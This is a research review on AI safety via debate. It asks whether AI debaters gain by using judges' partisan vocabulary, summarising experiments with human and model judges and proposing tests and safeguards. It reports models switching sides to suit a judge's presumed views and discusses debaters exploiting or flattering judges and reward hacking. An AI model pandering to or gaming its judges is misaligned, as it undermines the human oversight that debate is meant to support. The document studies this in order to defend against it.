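An experimenter could distinguish between the three explanations by counting partisan phrases in a model's speeches while changing one condition at a time. If the phrases come from arguing a side, they should change when the model switches positions, even if it has no information about the judge. If they come from adapting to the judge, they should change with the judge's politics while the position stays the same. If they come from training on judges' approval, a model trained with Republican judges should use more Republican phrases than an otherwise identical model trained with Democratic judges, even when both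 argue the same position and have no information about the judge.

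## AI debates before judges with strong prior beliefs

Training AI debaters on judges' approval would favour partisan wording only if that wording wins debates. Sounding like the judge's own side should matter most when the judge already holds a view on the subject, and researchers have run AI debates before such judges.

### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 because many people have firm views on the disease and experts have checked many of the facts. They selected 68 judges from 650 survey respondents. Half held mainstream views on matters such as vaccines and masks, and half were sceptics. The 121 claims were hard to settle from general beliefs alone. For example, a person who trusts masks could easily misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

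Judges first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Afterwards, the judges answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

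| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy came mostly from mainstream judges, whom a lone consultant often misled. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges ended with the right answer in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

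Rahman and colleagues also tested whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score:

*B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²*

Here *N* is the number of answers, *pᵢ* is the judge's confidence in answer *i* as a fraction, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Debate clearly harmed judges' calibration less, but 0.231 is still a poor score, since a judge with the same accuracy who gave 70% confidence every time would have scored 0.21. Judges were overconfident after both, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

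Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion strategies in each session. Debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, more often than consultants did. They seldom tried to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories. This is mildly reassuring, but the labels don't cover vocabulary, so a debater who cited conflicting evidence about the "death tax" would count as relying on evidence despite using a partisan term.

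Language models also served as judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as the human judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave it personas that copied the human judges' age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona.

The personas made the model more accurate without making it judge more like the people it imitated. After debate, persona judges gave the same answer as their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, while GPT-4o without a persona did so 67.9% of the time. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% whose mistakes were unrelated would already agree on

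*0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 61%*

of claims. These model judges are therefore poor evidence of how a Republican or a Democrat would react to a debater's wording.

In the debates where the debaters knew the judge's persona, both could have adapted their vocabulary to it. If both had flattered the judge equally, the advantages would have cancelled out, so the high accuracy does not show that flattery is harmless when only one side uses it.

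### Debaters that pick the judge's side

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used questions with no answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who needs to pass. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

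The researchers first asked four models for their own answers, repeating each question and then rewording it. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of the original 300. They treated the stable answers as the models' prior beliefs, though they acknowledge this is a weak measure of belief.

The researchers then wrote descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with the model. One model put duty ahead of retribution, for example, so its judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They gave the model the question and the judge's description, told it that its goal was to convince this judge, and had it choose a side to defend.

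The models often switched from their own answer to the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, but rarely did so when given no description of the judge. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as lone consultants.

A model that picks its position to suit the judge might also pick its words that way. The instructions for the debaters' speeches repeated the description of the judge, which would encourage this, but Carro and colleagues did not analyse vocabulary. Their experiment also cannot show whether pandering works, because the judge that decided the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was told to be objective.

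To compare how persuasive the models were, the researchers used Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If debaters A and B have ratings *E(A)* and *E(B)*, the predicted chance that A wins is

*1 / (1 + 10^((E(B) − E(A))/400))*

In debates where both sides spoke at once, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, so o3 should beat Claude about 64% of the time. Carro and colleagues also rated each model separately for arguing with and against its prior belief. All four models did better when they argued for their stated beliefs. The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

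The judge's own opinions may better explain why debaters won more often when defending their own beliefs. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, chose the same answer to a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating. If it shared the debaters' moral views, as models with similar training probably would, any debater would win more often by defending those views. In a separate comparison, another model rated the arguments that debaters made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. This suggests that debaters lost because the judge mostly went by the conclusion, rather than because they argued badly for things they did not believe.

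### Newer experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to factual questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The 507 human judges considered questions about little-known technologies, and about half began with a false belief about the technology. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them.

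Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance, while accuracy with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower, and with roughly a hundred people in each condition, chance could easily produce a nine-point gap in final accuracy. The study is therefore better evidence that debate helps people than that it beats consultancy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while most of the others showed no clear gain when they judged without an assigned belief.

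*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation alone shifted verdicts by about 8.6 percentage points in a study of 369 people.

None of these four experiments varied partisan vocabulary, so any prediction about its effect on AI debates has to be based on research about human speakers and on a few studies of how people respond to AI.

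### Would judges treat a debater as a partisan?

A person who says "death tax" in conversation has usually chosen her side, whereas an AI debater argues the side it is assigned. A judge who knows this has little reason to treat the debater's vocabulary as a sign of group membership. Jones and Harris (1967) described the general principle that people infer an attitude from a stated opinion when the speaker seems to have offered it freely rather than under pressure from the situation.

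Listeners don't always make enough allowance for a speaker's situation. According to Carleton College's *Jones & Harris (1967)*, 51 students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, whose writer had either chosen the position or been assigned it by an instructor. The experiment became early evidence of correspondence bias, the tendency to read attitudes into behaviour that the situation already explains. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a large 2018 project replicated a later study of this kind. Readers again judged the writer's attitude partly by the essay, despite the constraints on what the writer could say.

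DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, show that people can treat an AI system as a partisan, much as they would a person. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT try to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

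Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, which means that warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Warned participants wrote more and argued back more. A judge who reacted this way would question one debater harder than the other, which could expose real errors but would leave the opponent's errors less closely examined.

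DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants about the bias explicitly, so their result does not show that anyone would infer it from a few words. They also had no condition in which ChatGPT seemed to favour the participant's own party. The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants in the experiments on descriptions of Peter used wording to work out a speaker's group without being asked, though the evidence from those experiments is weak. Judges would probably distrust an AI debater they recognised as sounding like the other party, but it is less clear that they would favour one that sounded like their own.

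### Can an opponent cancel the advantage?

Debate has a built-in defence that a political speech lacks, because the opponent can object at once. Suppose that partisan wording adds *e* to a debater's chance of winning if the judge lets it pass, and that the judge accepts an objection to it with probability *a*, in which case the debater's chance falls by *k*. The wording still pays when

*(1 − a)·e > a·k*, which means *a < e / (e + k)*

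If a debater loses three times as much from a successful objection as it would have gained from the partisan wording, objections deter such wording only when judges accept more than a quarter of them.

Judges may not often accept the objection that a debater is using coded partisan language. A Republican judge who hears that a debater "talks like a Republican" may see nothing wrong with that. The objection is most convincing to a judge who already distrusts the other party's wording, and she needs it least. Explaining why a phrase is coded also takes up space. Debaters in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had 100 words a turn, and the explanation could use most of them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models using an AI judge, describes the same trade-off. Word limits stopped debaters from exploiting the judge, but they also left less room to explain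 subtle errors.

The length of a debate might weaken the effect of partisan wording even if nobody objects to it. Most experiments on partisan wording used a sentence or two, whereas a debate gives the judge evidence, replies and perhaps answers to her own questions. In the experiments by Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), extra detail reduced the effect of wording on opinions but didn't remove it. A longer speech would dilute a single partisan phrase such as "death tax", but it also has room for more such phrases and would not dilute partisan vocabulary used throughout.

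### A test that changes only the vocabulary

An experiment could settle much of this by showing judges the same debate in different vocabularies:

1. Choose policy questions in which each party has its own name for the same thing. Add some factual questions with known answers, such as what share of estates owe the estate tax, to see whether wording makes judges less accurate.
2. Have two models debate each question, then prepare three versions of one debater's speeches. One uses Republican terms, one uses Democratic terms and one uses neutral descriptions. Leave everything else unchanged, including the opponent's speeches.
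3. Show each version to randomly chosen Republican and Democratic judges. Have both debaters write each round's speech without seeing the other's, and swap the order in which judges read them. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the judge favoured whichever debater spoke second when that debater could reply within the round.
4. Record the verdict first, then how trustworthy, moral and open-minded each debater seemed, and finally which party each debater seemed to favour. Asking about party last keeps that question from affecting the other answers.

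The neutral version would show whether a debater gains by using the judge's vocabulary or only avoids a loss by not using the other party's. Each debater should also argue each position in each vocabulary, to separate the framing effect from the identity signal. The table shows how replacing "estate tax" with "death tax" should change a debater's chance of winning if only one of these two effects exists.

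| Position defended | Judge | Framing only | Identity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the tax | Republican | Rises | Rises |
| Abolish the tax | Democrat | Rises | Falls |
| Keep the tax | Republican | Falls | Rises |
| Keep the tax | Democrat | Falls | Falls |

Framing makes the tax sound worse, which helps whoever wants to abolish it. The identity signal helps with Republican judges, whatever the debater wants. Let *D* be the change in the chance of winning for a given position and judge. The identity effect is then

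*[D(abolish, Rep) + D(keep, Rep) − D(abolish, Dem) − D(keep, Dem)] / 4*

The effect of framing cancels out because it adds as much to one position as it takes from the other. It cancels even if Republicans and Democrats respond to the framing to different degrees, as long as each party's response is equally strong for both positions. If Republican judges trust a debater who says "death tax" because they think the name is accurate, the formula could still count their agreement as an effect of shared identity. Invented names such as "the Harlan bill" would avoid that problem, though judges would first have to learn which party uses which name.

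The test would need many more judges than the 507 in the largest of the four debate experiments. Suppose "death tax" raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points with Republicans and lowers it by 5 with Democrats. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 390 judges for each of the eight combinations of position, party and partisan wording, or more than 3,100 in total. Adding the neutral wording would bring the total to about 4,700.

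Model judges with partisan personas would be cheaper than human judges, but they could give misleading results. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that partisan personas made models' endorsements of political messages markedly more polarised, and cautions against using such models as substitutes for people. Model judges would still be useful for finding faults in the debate transcripts before people read them.

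Two additions would test the main reasons to expect no effect. In one, the opponent would object to the partisan phrase. In the other, judges would learn that a coin toss had decided the sides. If the wording affected verdicts just as much when judges knew this, they would not be adjusting enough for the random assignment.

### Rewriting the debate in neutral terms

Developers can consider safeguards before that test is run. The most direct is to have another model rewrite both debaters' speeches in neutral terms before the judge reads them. Such terms exist for some disputes. Walker told PsyPost that Democrats and Republicans in his experiment agreed that the neutral statements described the events accurately.

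"Estate tax" is a harder case. A rewriting program would probably choose it because it is the tax's legal name. But Chicago Booth notes that it is also the term Democrats use in Congress, so it would still hint at party affiliation.

A rewriter could try to cancel this out by mixing the two names. In the invented figures from the start of the report, "death tax" multiplies the odds of a Republican by 4 and "estate tax" multiplies the odds of a Democrat by 0.85/0.40, or about 2. If each mention counted as separate evidence, the names would balance when the share *x* of mentions that say "death tax" satisfied

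*x·ln 4 = (1 − x)·ln(0.85/0.40)*

This gives *x* ≈ 0.35. The rewriter would have to use a campaign slogan in about a third of all mentions to remove all information about party from the text. It could instead write "the federal tax on property that people leave when they die", but that is clumsy and brings death back into the name.

If both debaters use the same name for a policy, the name does not favour either one's identity, even if it is not perfectly neutral. When both say "estate tax", for example, the judge has no reason to infer from the name that one is more of a Democrat than the other. A Republican judge might still suspect that whoever runs the debate leans Democratic, but this would lower her trust in both debaters.

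The framing effect remains even if both debaters use the same name. The Ipsos poll suggests that if both say "death tax", the name could help the debater who wants to abolish the tax. Developers could show half the judges a debate that uses only "estate tax" and the other half one that uses only "death tax". If the verdicts differed, the developers would at least know that the answer depended on the name.

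Rewriting fails when the word itself is in dispute. PsyPost notes that many Republicans call the events at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 a "protest", while many Democrats call them an "insurrection" or a "riot". If the debate is about whether those events were an insurrection, replacing all three words with "the events of 6 January" would delete one debater's answer.

### Flags and mixed panels

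Flagging charged phrases keeps the debaters' words and adds a note that one party uses a phrase more than the other. This would help a judge who wants to correct for her own bias, but it would also draw judges' attention to signals they might have missed. A note that a phrase belongs to the other party resembles the warnings that made ChatGPT less persuasive, and an honest debater who used the phrase out of habit could lose the debate because of it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings that named the opposing party reduced persuasiveness significantly more than one that described bias in general terms. A general reminder to ignore party vocabulary might therefore be safer than a label on each phrase, though nobody has tested either in a debate.

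Flags also depend on a list of phrases. A list based on usage alone will include "estate tax", and judges who see the legal name of a tax flagged may stop taking the flags seriously.

Politically mixed panels don't require anyone to decide which words are neutral. As an invented example, suppose a debater who would otherwise win each judge's vote half the time uses Republican wording, which raises its chance to 55% with a Republican and lowers it to 40% with a Democrat. Before a single Republican judge, it wins 55% of the time. Before two Republicans and a Democrat who vote independently, it wins

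*0.55² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.40 ≈ 50%*

of the time, so the wording gains it nothing even though Republicans hold the majority. With two Democrats and one Republican, it wins only about 42% of the time. A covert signal that the Democrats missed would get around this protection.

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues gives some support for using panels of judges in general. When they combined human judges' answers into group votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. They did not select these groups by party, so the result does not show that political balance helps. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy. Panels should probably vote before any discussion, since it could expose judges to a debater's partisan phrases again.

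Panels of AI judges offer less protection, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.95 between the errors of identical small models. If *n* judges' errors have correlation *ρ*, the panel is worth roughly

*n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)*

independent judges, so seven of these models are worth about one. Mixing models from different developers did not make their errors independent either. Giving half of them Republican personas and half Democratic ones might produce a panel that looks balanced, but if all of them learned their idea of a Republican from the same text, they could miss the same signals.
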